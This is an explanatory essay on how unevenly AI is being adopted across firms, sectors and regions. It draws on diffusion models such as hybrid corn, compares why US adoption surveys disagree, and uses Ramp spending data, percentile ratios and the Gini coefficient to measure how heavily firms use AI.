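# Uneven Diffusion of AI Across Sectors, Firms and Regions: Measurement, Causes and Consequences

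## How technologies spread, and what AI-rich and AI-poor mean

Artificial intelligence is spreading through the economy quickly but very unevenly. Some firms, occupations and countries rely on it for much of their daily work, while others hardly use it. Among customers of Ramp, a US company that handles card payments and bills for businesses, the median firm spent $16.32 per employee per month on AI in October 2026, while the top 1 percent spent a median of $10,200 (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). The top figure varies from month to month, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* notes that late transactions can change it. An Atlanta Fed survey (2026) found a smaller but still large gap in firms' planned spending for the whole year. More than half expected to spend no more than $200 per employee, while the top 10 percent expected to spend at least $2,800.

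Such figures don't show whether the low spenders will catch up or settle permanently at a lower level of use. Economists have asked the same question about other technologies since the 1950s, and their vocabulary is useful here.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population of firms, workers or places over time. Researchers usually track it with an adoption rate, the share of a stated population that reports or shows any use in a stated period. This rate measures only the extensive margin, which is whether a firm or person uses AI at all. The intensive margin is how heavily adopters use it, and the two can differ widely. For example, 56.8 percent of the businesses on Ramp paid for AI in October 2026, but the top firms spent several hundred times as much on it per employee as the median firm. The think tank Brookings argued in a March 2026 briefing that broad economic growth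 needs progress on both margins.

### The S-shaped curve

New technologies tend to spread along an S. Take-up is slow at first, then speeds up, then flattens out as the supply of non-users shrinks. The usual formula for this shape is the logistic curve:

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

A(t) is the adoption rate at time t, K is the ceiling at which adoption finally settles, r is the speed, and t0 is the midpoint, the date when adoption reaches half its ceiling and grows fastest. The formula can be derived by assuming that people copy each other, so that growth at any moment equals r × A × (1 − A/K). Growth is slow early on, when there are few users to copy (A is small), and late on, when few people are left to persuade (1 − A/K is small).

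The classic application is to hybrid corn, which was grown from crossed inbred lines and yielded about 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary varieties. American farmers adopted it at very different times and rates. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted a separate logistic curve to each state and crop-reporting district, and summarized the regional differences with three numbers per place: an origin (the date at which hybrids covered 10 percent of the corn acreage), a slope and a ceiling. According to *Technology Diffusion* (Stokey, 2020), the curves fitted closely in all 132 districts.

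Hybrid corn spread later in the South, where parts of Alabama and Georgia passed 10 percent adoption only after 1948, compared with 1936 in parts of Iowa. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality, seed companies went first to the densest markets, and good southern hybrids did not appear until the mid-1940s. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, cautions against blaming southern farmers for slowness without considering this. By 1959 adoption in the South was still rising, towards roughly 70 to 80 percent.

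On the western edge of the Corn Belt, by contrast, use of hybrid seed had already levelled off at roughly 30 to 60 percent. Yields in western Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota were so low and erratic that hybrid seed was profitable only on the better land or under irrigation. So some regions lagged mostly because they adopted late, while others were already close to the highest level of use they were likely to reach.

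Griliches traced all three numbers largely to profit. A 20 percent gain adds more bushels on rich land than on poor land, so farmers on rich land had reason to switch sooner and more completely, and seed companies had reason to serve them first. Stokey points out that places with low ceilings were also slower to reach them. Laggards are therefore hard to sort neatly, because the same cause can make a place start late, adopt slowly and stop at a lower level.

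Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, used much the same method to study how fast firms in coal, steel, brewing and railroads adopted twelve innovations. According to Stokey, the time it took for half of the firms to adopt ranged from 0.9 to 15 years and averaged 7.8. More profitable innovations spread faster, and those that required a large outlay relative to a firm's assets spread more slowly. All twelve eventually reached every firm in the data, so Mansfield could set the ceiling at 100 percent and study speed alone. These results are encouraging for the catch-up view, but they cover only the larger firms in each industry, and nearly all the innovations were heavy equipment that cut costs substantially. They may not apply to a small care home considering a chatbot, which is arguably more like a farm in a dry part of Kansas.

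### Late start or lower ceiling

A small example shows why the two kinds of laggard are hard to tell apart. Suppose two sectors each have a ceiling of 100 percent and a speed r of 1 per year, at which adoption climbs from 12 to 88 percent in four years, about the pace of some Corn Belt districts. One sector starts two years after the other. When the leader is at 50 percent, the late starter is at 12, a gap of 38 points. A year later the leader is at 73 percent and the late starter at 27, and the gap peaks at 46 points. After another year it is back to 38 points, and it continues to close from there.

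Another sector might start at the same time as the leader and move at the same speed, but have an adoption ceiling of only 24 percent, perhaps because most of its firms have little work for which AI would be profitable.

| Years after the leader reaches 50% | Leader | Late starter | Low-ceiling sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12% | 12% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 18% |
| 2 | 88% | 50% | 21% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% | 24% |
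| 6 | 100% | 98% | 24% |

In year 0, the late starter and the low-ceiling sector are both 38 points behind, and both gaps have been widening and will widen further over the next year. Six years later, the late starter has almost caught up, while the low-ceiling sector is 76 points behind. So we cannot distinguish a late start from a lower ceiling by measuring the gap once, even if we also know that it is growing.

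While adoption is still low, extra years of data do little to distinguish a late start from a low ceiling. Far below its ceiling, the logistic curve is almost exponential, A(t) ≈ K × e^(r(t − t0)), so a lower ceiling K and a later midpoint t0 have the same effect. With r = 1, a two-year delay multiplies early adoption by e^(−2), or about 0.135, and so does cutting the ceiling from 100 percent to 13.5 percent. Anyone fitting a curve to the first few years of AI use therefore has to get the ceiling from other evidence. Griliches fitted his ceilings by hand even though his data ran to 1956, when many districts were near the end of their curves.

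The ratio between leader and laggard is a bit more informative than the gap in points. For the late starter in the example, the ratio falls from about 7 in the earliest years to 4 in year 0 and eventually to 1. For the low-ceiling sector, it stays at about 4. The ratio rises in neither case, so simple catch-up does not easily explain a recent figure from OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*. In June 2026, the top 10 percent of OpenAI's business customers generated 8.3 times as many tokens (units of text) per active user as typical customers, up from 2.6 times in January. In an interview with the news site Semafor (Capelouto (2026), *The gap is widening between corporate AI adopters and laggards*), OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, likened the gap to the early internet, when the rest caught up once the productivity gains were proven. He may be right, but a late start on a shared curve would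 not triple the ratio in five months. The logistic curve fits this case only loosely, because text per user has no natural ceiling and OpenAI ranks its customers afresh every month. My best guess is that a second curve started on top of the old one as the heaviest users moved to agents, which carry out long tasks and produce far more text than a chatbot does.

The formula's fixed ceiling, K, is a general weakness. Griliches expected the ceilings for corn to move as better hybrids arrived, and decades later he described time in the curve as "essentially exogenous", meaning that adoption rises with time whatever happens to the technology. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) calls the resulting error *low ceiling bias*. Its remedy is to add up three overlapping logistic curves, one for each wave of AI capability. Ramp's figures show how easily a pause can be mistaken for a ceiling.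 Its *Business AI adoption flatlines* put paid adoption at 45 percent of businesses in November 2025, with no growth from the month before. Eleven months later it was 56.8 percent. Ramp revised its method in June 2026, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but a ceiling of 45 percent would have been too low.

Moving ceilings are typical of general-purpose technologies (GPTs, not to be confused with OpenAI's models of that name), such as electricity and computing, which are useful in most sectors and keep improving. Their benefits also come slowly, because a firm that buys access to an AI model still has to put its data in order, train its staff and rearrange its work. Economists call this spending complementary investment. The costs come before the benefits, so measured productivity can dip before it rises, a pattern called the productivity J-curve. A firm that has yet to make these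 investments is a late starter, while one for which they would be unprofitable has a low ceiling, at least until the technology gets cheaper or better.

Another approach is to compare AI with an earlier technology at the same stage of adoption. Watanabe (2026), in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, took each European country's rate of generative AI use in 2025 and looked for a year when internet use there was within five percentage points of it. Sixteen of 35 countries had such a year. In those countries, the gap in use between people with high and low education was typically 28.6 points for AI and 56.4 points for the internet. The comparison leaves out countries where the internet spread early, including Germany, France and Sweden, and the difference between the two gaps shrinks to 10 or 11 points when the matching accounts for changes in the population's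 education. Still, this is some evidence that the education gap in AI use is narrower than the internet's was at a similar stage.

A gap in adoption can have lasting effects even after it closes. Hybrid corn spread earliest and fastest in areas that were already good for corn, and Griliches thought that such a lag between regions could by itself produce long-run differences in their incomes.

### AI-rich and AI-poor

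Watanabe also cites a 2003 argument about the internet by Jan van Dijk and Kenneth Hacker, who held that gaps in skills and usage were likely to grow even if gaps in physical access narrowed as everyone got connected. Lin (2025), in *Beyond Automation*, applies this idea to AI and divides sectors into "AI-rich" and "AI-poor". Lin classes finance, consulting and digital services as AI-rich because they have the computing capacity, the data systems and managers who are ready to use them. Education, care work, retail and public administration are classed as AI-poor, held back by tight budgets and old, fragmented IT. The categories are loose, and Lin lists manufacturing as AI-poor in one passage but omits it from the list in another.

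In the paper, Haocheng Lin, a computer scientist at University College London, mainly synthesises other people's surveys, consultancy reports and labour studies. Lin describes the sectors by their working conditions and gives no adoption rate at which a sector stops being AI-poor. Lin also takes the pessimistic view that early adopters build on their advantages while late adopters face rising barriers, but bases this on how earlier technologies spread and does not test it on AI. The labels are still useful, and they apply easily to firms, places and institutions. An AI-rich university, for instance, makes deep and sustained use of capable AI, while an AI-poor one makes little or none.

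"Sustained" matters in that definition because Lin distinguishes nominal access to AI from lasting use. Two people may have accounts with the same chatbot, and an adoption rate would count both as users. One has a steady supply of computing power, training and an employer who lets her experiment, so AI becomes part of how she works and she gets better at it with practice. The other runs into usage limits, has had no training, and asks only an occasional question when stuck. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) similarly distinguishes a "first-level" divide in access from a "second-level" divide in use, and describes the causes of the second as less clear.

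Corn farmers adopted hybrid seed in a similar way. Almost none of them planted all their corn acreage with it the first time they tried it. They planted a small patch, saw the results, and planted more the next year, so for a while the share of farmers using hybrids was well above the share of corn land planted with them. In the Corn Belt the land share caught up, reaching close to 100 percent by 1959. But those farmers could run a fair trial on their own fields. Someone with a capped account and no training gets a much poorer test of what AI can do, and according to Lin, this can keep their use occasional.

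## Why surveys of AI adoption disagree

AI adoption is harder to define than the adoption of hybrid corn, where researchers agreed that a field either held hybrid seed or didn't. Most estimates of AI adoption come from asking people, and the results vary widely. Crane, Green and Soto (2025), writing for the US Federal Reserve Board, compared 16 surveys and found that estimates of AI use at work in mid-2024 ran from about 5 to 40 percent. By the end of 2025 the range was wider. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared three American surveys with headline rates of 18, 41 and 78 percent.

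If the 18 percent figure is right, most of the S-curve could still lie ahead, and nearly every laggard might be a late starter. If the 78 percent figure is right, the curve must be close to flattening, and the firms that still don't use AI seem more likely to face a low ceiling on adoption.

### The three surveys

| | Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Real-Time Population Survey | Survey of Business Uncertainty |
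|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | US Census Bureau | Economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming | Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta |
| Respondents | Businesses with employees | Individuals | Business executives |
| What counts as use | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | Any use of generative AI for one's job | The firm currently uses any of seven listed technologies |
| Answers | About 20,000 every two weeks | 5,000 to 6,000 a quarter | 1,032 in November 2025 |
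| Rate in late 2025 | 18% of firms | 41% of workers | 78%, employment-weighted |

The Census Bureau's survey is by far the largest. Each year the Bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses and divides them into six panels. It surveys one panel of about 200,000 every two weeks, so each business is contacted every twelve weeks. The sample includes firms of every size, but *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) lists exclusions including farms, railroads, religious organizations and government.

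Answering the survey is voluntary, and Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, report a response rate of around 10 percent for the twelve weeks of collection that began in November 2025. That still produced some 117,000 responses, enough to make random sampling error tiny but not to rule out bias. The Bureau adjusts for missing answers by giving extra weight to respondents that share a state, sector or size group with the businesses that didn't answer. But it uses only three size groups, and the top one is "20 or more employees", so a firm with 25 staff can stand in for one with 25,000. The adjustment also doesn't help if firms that use AI are more or less willing than others to fill in an online government form.

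Bick, Blandin and Deming survey people instead of firms. Their core question, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", sets no minimum, so a person who once asked a chatbot to tidy up an email could say yes. It leaves out older kinds of AI, such as the machine-learning systems that banks use to flag fraud. The adoption rate depends heavily on how much use counts. In November 2025, 40.7 percent of workers reported any use at work and 35.2 percent reported use in the previous week, but only 12 percent reported daily use. Allen gives the number of responses to this survey but no response rate.

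The Atlanta Fed recruits executives by telephone, confirms their position and company, and then surveys them online each month without paying them. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, analyzed this panel's answers together with those from similar panels in Britain, Germany and Australia. They consider the lack of payment a strength because paid online surveys of executives can attract impostors, who by one estimate made up as much as 80 percent of respondents. About 70 percent of the Atlanta panel are chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers.

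The Atlanta Fed gives these executives a list: text generation using large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots), visual content creation, data processing using machine learning, image processing using machine learning, robotics, autonomous vehicles, and "other". A firm counts as an adopter if its executive ticks at least one. Allen reports no response rate for this panel either. The closest guide is the CFO Survey, a similar panel that Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve. According to its *AI Survey Appendix*, 602 finance executives answered questions about AI in the last quarter of 2025, which is 24 percent of everyone on the survey's list, or 45 percent of those who had taken part at least once in the previous two years.

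### Counting firms and counting employees

The 18 percent and the 78 percent don't measure the same thing. In the Census figure every business counts once. In the Atlanta Fed figure a business counts in proportion to its number of employees. Write uᵢ = 1 if firm i uses AI and 0 if it doesn't, nᵢ for its number of employees, and N for the number of firms. Then

Firm-weighted rate = Σ uᵢ / N

Employment-weighted rate = Σ nᵢuᵢ / Σ nᵢ

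Suppose an economy has nine firms with 10 employees each and one firm with 910, and only the largest firm uses AI. The firm-weighted adoption rate is 1/10, or 10 percent, and the employment-weighted rate is 910/1,000, or 91 percent. Both are correct, but the employment-weighted rate is the share of workers whose employer uses AI somewhere in the firm. The share of workers who use AI themselves may be much lower, since most of the 910 may never use it.

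Published data rarely show individual firms, but the same calculation works with size classes. If aₖ is the adoption rate in class k, fₖ the class's share of all firms and eₖ its share of all employment, the firm-weighted rate is Σ fₖaₖ and the employment-weighted rate is Σ eₖaₖ. The software developer Simon Willison charted the Census rates by firm size in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), averaging the six surveys up to October 4, 2026. Among firms with fewer than 50 employees the rates ranged only from 21.1 to 23.8 percent, so 23 percent is close enough for all of them. The shares of firms and employment come from Allen.

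| Employees | Adoption rate | Share of firms | Share of employment | Adds to firm-weighted rate | Adds to employment-weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 23% | 95% | 26.6% | 21.9 | 6.1 |
| 50–99 | 27.9% | 2.6% | 7.6% | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 100–249 | 33.5% | 1.5% | 9.7% | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 250 or more | 40.7% | 0.9% | 56.2% | 0.4 | 22.9 |
| All | | | | about 23 | about 34 |

The first total matches the average of the six national rates that the Census Bureau published for these surveys, which is also about 23 percent. Firms with 250 or more employees contribute almost nothing to the first total but two-thirds of the second.

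The 34 percent is probably too low. The top size class has no upper limit, and the calculation treats a firm with 300 employees and one with 300,000 as equally likely to use AI. Census data from a year earlier suggest that they aren't. Bonney and colleagues, using individual firms' answers, found a firm-weighted rate of 18 percent and an employment-weighted rate of 32 percent between November 2025 and January 2026. In Willison's chart, only about 30 percent of firms with 250 or more employees used AI in those months. An average of class rates cannot exceed the highest of them, so the rate could reach 32 percent only if the very largest firms used AI more than the rest of their class. The employment-weighted rate was roughly 1.8 times the firm-weighted rate, about the same ratio as in February 2024, when the rates were 9 and 5 percent. If that ratio still held in October 2026, the employment-weighted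 rate was nearer 41 percent than 34.

Even 41 percent is far below 78 percent, and the 78 percent figure is almost a year older. The make-up of the Atlanta Fed's panel does not close the gap either. Firms with 250 or more employees gave 27.4 percent of the panel's answers but make up only 0.9 percent of all firms. Yet applying the panel's mix of firm sizes to the October Census rates gives only 31 percent, compared with the Atlanta Fed's own figure of 69.4 percent when every respondent is counted equally.

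Allen thinks differences in samples and units of analysis are probably the biggest reason the surveys disagree. That seems right for the gap between the Census rate and the survey of workers, which shrinks from 23 points to 9 when the Census rate is weighted by employment. It seems wrong for the gap between 18 and 78 percent, because employment weighting accounts for only 14 of those 60 points.

### The wording of the question

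Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how surveys define AI and its use. The Census Bureau came close to testing this in November 2025, when it changed its survey question. Until then it had asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that this wording was meant to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails.

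But firms mostly use AI outside production. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), co-written by the three economists behind the survey of workers, reports that among businesses in the European Union that use AI, 35 percent use it for marketing and sales, 31 percent for organizing business processes and only 21 percent for production. Ramp, which publishes a rival index, complained in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* that the Census Bureau's wording was also confusing. A software company makes no "goods" in the way a widget factory does, and might not know how to answer.

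On November 17, 2025, the Bureau changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", and the measured rate jumped from about 10 to 17 percent. Hardly any of this increase was growth in adoption. A government shutdown had stopped collection for the six weeks before the change, but the old series had risen by only 3.9 points in a year, and at that pace it would have risen by about half a point in six weeks.

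The new wording also narrowed the relative difference between sectors. In Allen's figures, professional services went from about 23 to 33 percent and manufacturing from about 5 to 12, so the ratio between them fell from nearly 5 to less than 3. This ratio is normally a better guide to catch-up than the gap in percentage points, but here the change in wording lowered it without any increase in adoption by manufacturers. Comparing figures from before and after the November 2025 change therefore can't show whether a sector started adopting AI late or will level off at a lower rate.

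The new American question may still miss a good deal of AI use. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates a survey that gives firms a list of eight AI technologies and asks whether they use any of them, for any purpose. In European countries, the resulting rate is on average five times the rate for production alone. The St. Louis Fed economists applied this relationship to the 7 percent of American firms that reported using AI in production in early 2025, and estimated that 34 percent used it for any purpose. The rate from the new American question was 17 percent. The economists suspect that firms recall fewer uses when asked a general question with a few examples than when given a list. That is plausible, but their estimate depends heavily on American firms using AI as European firms do. The American rate rose by a factor of only 1.7 when the question was broadened, perhaps because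 many respondents had already been interpreting "producing goods or services" broadly.

The Atlanta Fed's list of seven technologies should have a similar effect. A warehouse manager may not think of the sorting machines as AI, but will tick "robotics" if it is listed. When the Atlanta Fed counts only firms that use LLMs to generate text, the employment-weighted adoption rate drops from 78 to 54 percent.

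The Census Bureau has a figure to compare with that 54 percent. Its second AI supplement, which ran from November 2025 to February 2026, also asked businesses whether their workers used generative AI for particular tasks, such as writing or searching for information. Bonney and colleagues found such use in 23 percent of firms, or 41 percent when firms are weighted by employment. Some firms reported AI use by their workers but not in any business function, and others reported the reverse.

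Weighting both surveys by employment narrows the 60-point gap to 46 points (32 against 78 percent). Restricting both roughly to generative AI in everyday work narrows it further, to 13 points (41 against 54 percent). The remaining gap may be somewhat larger, because generative AI also makes images, which the Atlanta Fed lists separately. Still, definitions account for more of the original disagreement than weighting does.

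The Census Bureau's employment-weighted rate of 41 percent equals the share of workers who told Bick, Blandin and Deming that they use generative AI at work. As Crane, Green and Soto pointed out, the employment-weighted rate should be clearly higher. If 40 people in a firm of 100 use a chatbot, the firm adds 100 people to that rate but only 40 to the rate for workers. Unless the worker survey overstates use, the people who fill in the Census form must be unaware of some of the AI use in their firms. Allen doubts that hidden use by employees still explains much, because executives surveyed by the Atlanta Fed report such high rates, but those executives aren't the people who answer the Census survey.

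### Who answers

The disagreement that remains after accounting for wording and weighting is harder to explain. Part of it may come from how much respondents know. Yotzov and colleagues argue that senior executives are well placed to describe their own firms and have reason to be well informed. The Census Bureau can't count on reaching such a person, and in late 2025 about 10 or 11 percent of its respondents said they did not know whether the business used AI. The Bureau includes these answers in the total when it calculates the adoption rate. Excluding them would raise the rate from 18 percent to about 20, so they explain little of the disagreement. Respondents who wrongly answer "no" could matter more, but nobody has counted them.

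The panel may be unusual in ways that weights can't fix. A firm whose finance chief agrees to answer a central bank's questions every month, unpaid, may be better run than others of its size, and the panel studies find that more productive firms are more likely to use AI. The exclusion of very small firms is a lesser problem. According to slides by Yotzov and colleagues, the panel draws on firms with at least 10 employees, whereas about 57 percent of American firms have fewer than five, but these firms employ few people and so matter little when results are weighted by employment.

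Other well-known figures cover populations less representative of the whole economy. Nearly nine in ten respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey reported regular AI use in at least one business function, but the investor Nathan Benaich points out in *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) that 36 percent of the survey's 1,719 respondents worked for organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes more than half of "all businesses" as paying for AI in September 2026, but the figure comes from payment records of Ramp's customers.

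Executives may also overstate their firms' use of AI because they feel they ought to be using it. Allen suggests that employees had reason to keep quiet soon after ChatGPT appeared, when firms worried about leaks and security, but that senior leaders may now want to look efficient. No one has measured how much this inflates the reported adoption rates, but one result counts against a large effect. Around 90 percent of the firms in the four-country study reported that AI had not changed their employment or productivity over the past three years. Executives who exaggerated their use of AI would presumably have claimed some benefits too.

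A simpler explanation is that people can tick an item on a list even if they use AI very little. In the Atlanta Fed's survey, 35 percent of respondents said they used AI for up to an hour in their own working week, and another 29 percent said between one and five hours. The Census Bureau intended its first question to capture substantial use, and Allen suspects that some businesses still read the newer one that way. Two people at the same firm could then honestly give different answers, because one of them doesn't think an hour of chatbot use a week is worth mentioning.

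Surveys also differ because they are taken at different times, and AI use is rising quickly. In the British panel, 61 percent of firms used AI in February to April 2025, and 71 percent did in November 2025 to January 2026. Two identical surveys taken six months apart could easily differ by five points.

### "Super Intelligence" and the latest rate

The Census Bureau reworded its question again in October 2026 to comply with Executive Order 14434, issued in September. Since October 19, the Bureau has asked about the use of "Super Intelligence or SI" in any business function, with a note in brackets that this used to be called artificial intelligence.

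The examples changed at the same time, from technologies such as machine learning and voice recognition to mostly uses, such as data analysis, marketing, coding, customer service and forecasting. Small shops might answer no more often because "Super Intelligence" sounds grander than anything they use, while the familiar office tasks might lead more firms to answer yes.

The first results suggest that neither made much difference. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, from the consultancy Kent Applied, tabulates every national rate since November 2025. The last survey under the old wording, covering the two weeks to October 4, found that 24.6 percent of businesses had used AI. The first two under the new wording found 24.2 and 25.0 percent. A dip of 0.4 points is ordinary, since the rate fell by 1.4 points between two surveys the previous winter.

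Consecutive surveys go to different panels, so it is better to compare each panel with its own previous answers. The two panels that saw the new wording had last answered twelve weeks earlier, and their rates had since risen by 2.4 and 2.6 points, from 21.8 and 22.4 percent. In the six surveys before the change, the twelve-week rise ranged from 1.8 to 3.2 points, so the trend seems to have continued through the rewording. However, this is only two surveys, and with a response rate of about 10 percent, a panel's respondents can change between surveys, so noise could hide an effect of half a point or so. The health care rate fell by 3 points at the change, but it had risen by 2.8 points in the survey just before.

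The latest rate in the table is 25.0 percent, for October 19 to November 1, 2026, up from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025. The rate rose by about 2 points in the first six months and by more than 5 in the next six, as in the lower part of an S-curve. Small firms seem to have adopted AI later. Between December and May, use rose significantly only among firms with at least 20 employees, and fewer than 20 percent of firms with four or fewer employees used AI. That smallest group averaged 23.3 percent over the six surveys to October 4.

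### Which survey answers which question

The Census Bureau's survey is the best source for the share of American businesses that use AI, as Allen concludes. It is the only one of the three whose sample resembles the population of firms, most of which are tiny. Its answers also predicted later use fairly well. Around the start of 2026, firms' plans implied that about 22 percent would be using AI within six months, and in July the rate was between 21.5 and 21.8 percent. This suggests that respondents mean much the same thing by "use" from one round of the survey to the next, but it doesn't prove that the level is right. The evidence on wording suggests that 25 percent is somewhat low if casual use counts.

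Asking workers is a better way to measure the share of them who use generative AI. The survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming has asked them every quarter since August 2024. The data behind Allen's charts, in the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data*, show use at work rising from 33 to 41 percent by November 2025.

Allen treats the Atlanta Fed's 78 percent as a good upper bound on the share of people with access to AI tools at work. The bound is generous because if a company's only AI is a warehouse robot, all its employees count, including its accountants. The 54 percent figure for LLMs is more useful for anyone interested in chatbots and agents. Until recently, the survey had included questions about AI only once, so it could not track laggards over time. Yotzov and colleagues planned to repeat the questions every six months from May 2026 and to add Canada,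 Mexico, South Africa and South Korea.

The Census series is the natural choice for checking whether laggards are catching up, as long as the comparison starts after November 2025. That gives about a year of data, which is short for estimating a ceiling on adoption. The series also records only whether a firm uses AI, so a bakery that asks a chatbot for a slogan every two weeks counts the same as a bank that runs thousands of agents continuously.

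## Measuring how much firms use AI, from payments and usage logs

Firms differ much less in whether they pay for AI than in how much they spend on it. In September 2026, 80 percent of information businesses on Ramp paid for AI, 2.4 times the share of accommodation and food businesses (33 percent). These were the highest and lowest shares among the seven sectors in Ramp's index (Ramp, 2026). Among the businesses that paid, the top 1 percent spent about 600 times as much per employee as the median business.

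Adoption and spending can rank firms in opposite orders. Large businesses on Ramp are more likely than small ones to pay for AI (66 against 50 percent). But TechInformed (2026), reporting on Ramp's summer data, gives a median of $23 per employee per month for paying businesses with fewer than 25 staff and $3 for those with 100 or more. Part of this gap arises because spending is divided by headcount and only paying firms are counted. A two-person firm that buys one $20 subscription spends $10 per employee, and if it cancels, it drops out of the spending figures. A firm of 200 that buys 30 such subscriptions spends $3 per employee.

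Payment records and usage logs are the two main ways to measure how deeply firms use AI without surveying them. Payment records cover many AI providers but show only how much firms spend. Usage logs, which AI providers keep, show what customers do, but each provider's logs cover only its own products.

### Ramp's payment records

Ramp builds its index from the card payments, invoices and bank transfers of more than 85,000 American businesses. Its software identifies payments for AI from merchants' names and the line items on receipts and bills. These payments include subscriptions to chatbots and coding agents, tokens bought from model providers for a company's own software, and rented computing power. A business counts as an adopter in any month it makes at least one such payment.

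In June 2026 Ramp also began to publish AI spending per employee. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) justified the change by saying that adoption was rapidly approaching 100 percent, although the index was still only 56 percent in July. Ramp divides each business's monthly AI spending by its number of employees, leaving out businesses that paid nothing. It reports the median for all paying businesses, for the top 10 percent and for the top 1 percent. The last two medians are the 95th and 99.5th percentiles of paying businesses.

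| Ramp's 2026 data | Top 1% | Top 10% | Median business | Top 1% ÷ median | Top 10% ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published June 9 | $7,449 | $611 | $11.38 | 655 | 54 |
| July, first version | $7,400 | $650 | $11.95 | 619 | 54 |
| August, later version | $8,568 | $740 | $14.74 | 581 | 50 |
| September, before revision | $9,568 | $813 | $15.70 | 609 | 52 |
| October, first version | $10,200 | $801 | $16.32 | 625 | 49 |

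In the July figures, spending at the top seemed to have stopped rising, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* described businesses as "hitting their limit on AI spend". A month later Ramp reported that the top 1 percent had cut spending by 9.7 percent in August, from $7,976 to $7,205. It suggested that spending fell because engineers were on vacation and AI companies had cut their prices.

The pause disappeared in later data. Ramp's figure for August is now $8,568, and spending rose further in September and October. Late transactions had already raised the July figure from about $7,400 to about $8,000. They can change the figures this much because the top 1 percent contains only about 500 businesses. Revisions can also lower the figures. The 9 percent rise that Kharazian reported for October implies a September figure of about $9,360, about $200 below the one in the table. The latest month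 for the top group is therefore weak evidence of either a boom or a slump.

The last two columns of the table bear more directly on whether laggards are catching up. Between the June release and October, spending rose by about 37 percent in the top 1 percent of businesses and by 43 percent at the median. Kharazian calls growth at the median relatively sluggish. That is true in dollars, with the median at 93 cents in October, but in percentage terms the median business roughly kept pace with the top. This early in adoption, a steady ratio between the two is consistent with laggards having started late, and also with their spending eventually leveling off at a lower amount. The comparison is also rough because Ramp's sample grew from about 70,000 to 85,000 businesses, and each month's median includes new businesses that are mostly light users.

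Spending at the top grew faster earlier in the year. The Taiwanese reporter 方 (2026) writes in *美企前1%大戶月砸萬美元！每名員工AI支出暴增三倍* that October spending in the top 1 percent was three times its January level. That implies about $3,400 in January, so spending more than doubled by the June release and then rose by about another third by October.

Payments also understate growth in use when prices fall. Between the weeks ending September 25 and October 23, spending on tokens rose by 8.9 percent among the customers whose token use Ramp tracks, while the number of tokens rose by 37.1 percent. Prices also differ between models. In July, Anthropic's most expensive model, Fable 5, accounted for 6 percent of the tokens these businesses bought from Anthropic but 11.4 percent of their spending on them.

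Ramp's heaviest spenders are also unusual. According to Kharazian, most are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, and engineering teams account for 72 percent of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Venture-backed businesses spend a median of $76 per employee per month, compared with $7 at businesses owned by private equity. Some of the top spenders probably sell AI products and buy tokens as an input to them. Spending of $10,200 per employee may not indicate what an ordinary manufacturer will spend.

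Ramp's data cover only its own customers, and only the payments that pass through its system. They miss employees who use free tools or pay for their own accounts. The FRED Blog notes that they also miss AI features built into other software, so a hospital whose staff use an assistant bundled with their word processor could look like a non-user. Ramp also sells a product for tracking token spending, so it stands to gain when finance departments worry about AI bills.

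### Percentile ratios and the Gini coefficient

A percentile ratio divides the level of use at one percentile by the level at another. P90/P50, for example, divides use at the 90th percentile, which one firm in ten exceeds, by use at the median. Ramp's P99.5/P50 ratio is 625 and its P95/P50 ratio is 49 for the same businesses in the same month, so a percentile ratio means little unless the percentiles are reported with it. It also doesn't reflect use by the firms between the two percentiles.

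The Gini coefficient uses the whole distribution. It starts from the Lorenz curve, which ranks firms from the lightest user to the heaviest and plots the share of all AI use that the bottom 10 percent, 20 percent and so on account for. If every firm used the same amount, the curve would be a straight diagonal line. The more a few firms dominate, the further it sags below the diagonal. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve. For n firms, with Lᵢ as the share of total use that the i lightest users account for and L₀ = 0,

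G = 1 − (1/n) × Σ (Lᵢ₋₁ + Lᵢ)

Suppose five firms have equal numbers of AI users. The table gives their output tokens per user, in millions, in January and under two possible outcomes for June.

| Firm | January | June, same leader | June, new leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 83 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| D | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| E | 26 | 83 | 8 |
| Top firm ÷ middle firm | 2.6 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
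| Gini coefficient | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

In January the total is 60. The lightest user accounts for 4/60 of it, or 6.7 percent, and the lightest two together account for 20 percent. The lightest three, four and five account for 36.7, 56.7 and 100 percent. Adding each cumulative share to the one before it, then summing the results, gives 0.067 + 0.267 + 0.567 + 0.933 + 1.567 = 3.4, so the Gini coefficient is 1 − 3.4/5 = 0.32. A Gini of 0 means all firms use AI equally. If one firm accounted for all the use, the Gini would be 0.8 with five firms and close to 1 with thousands.

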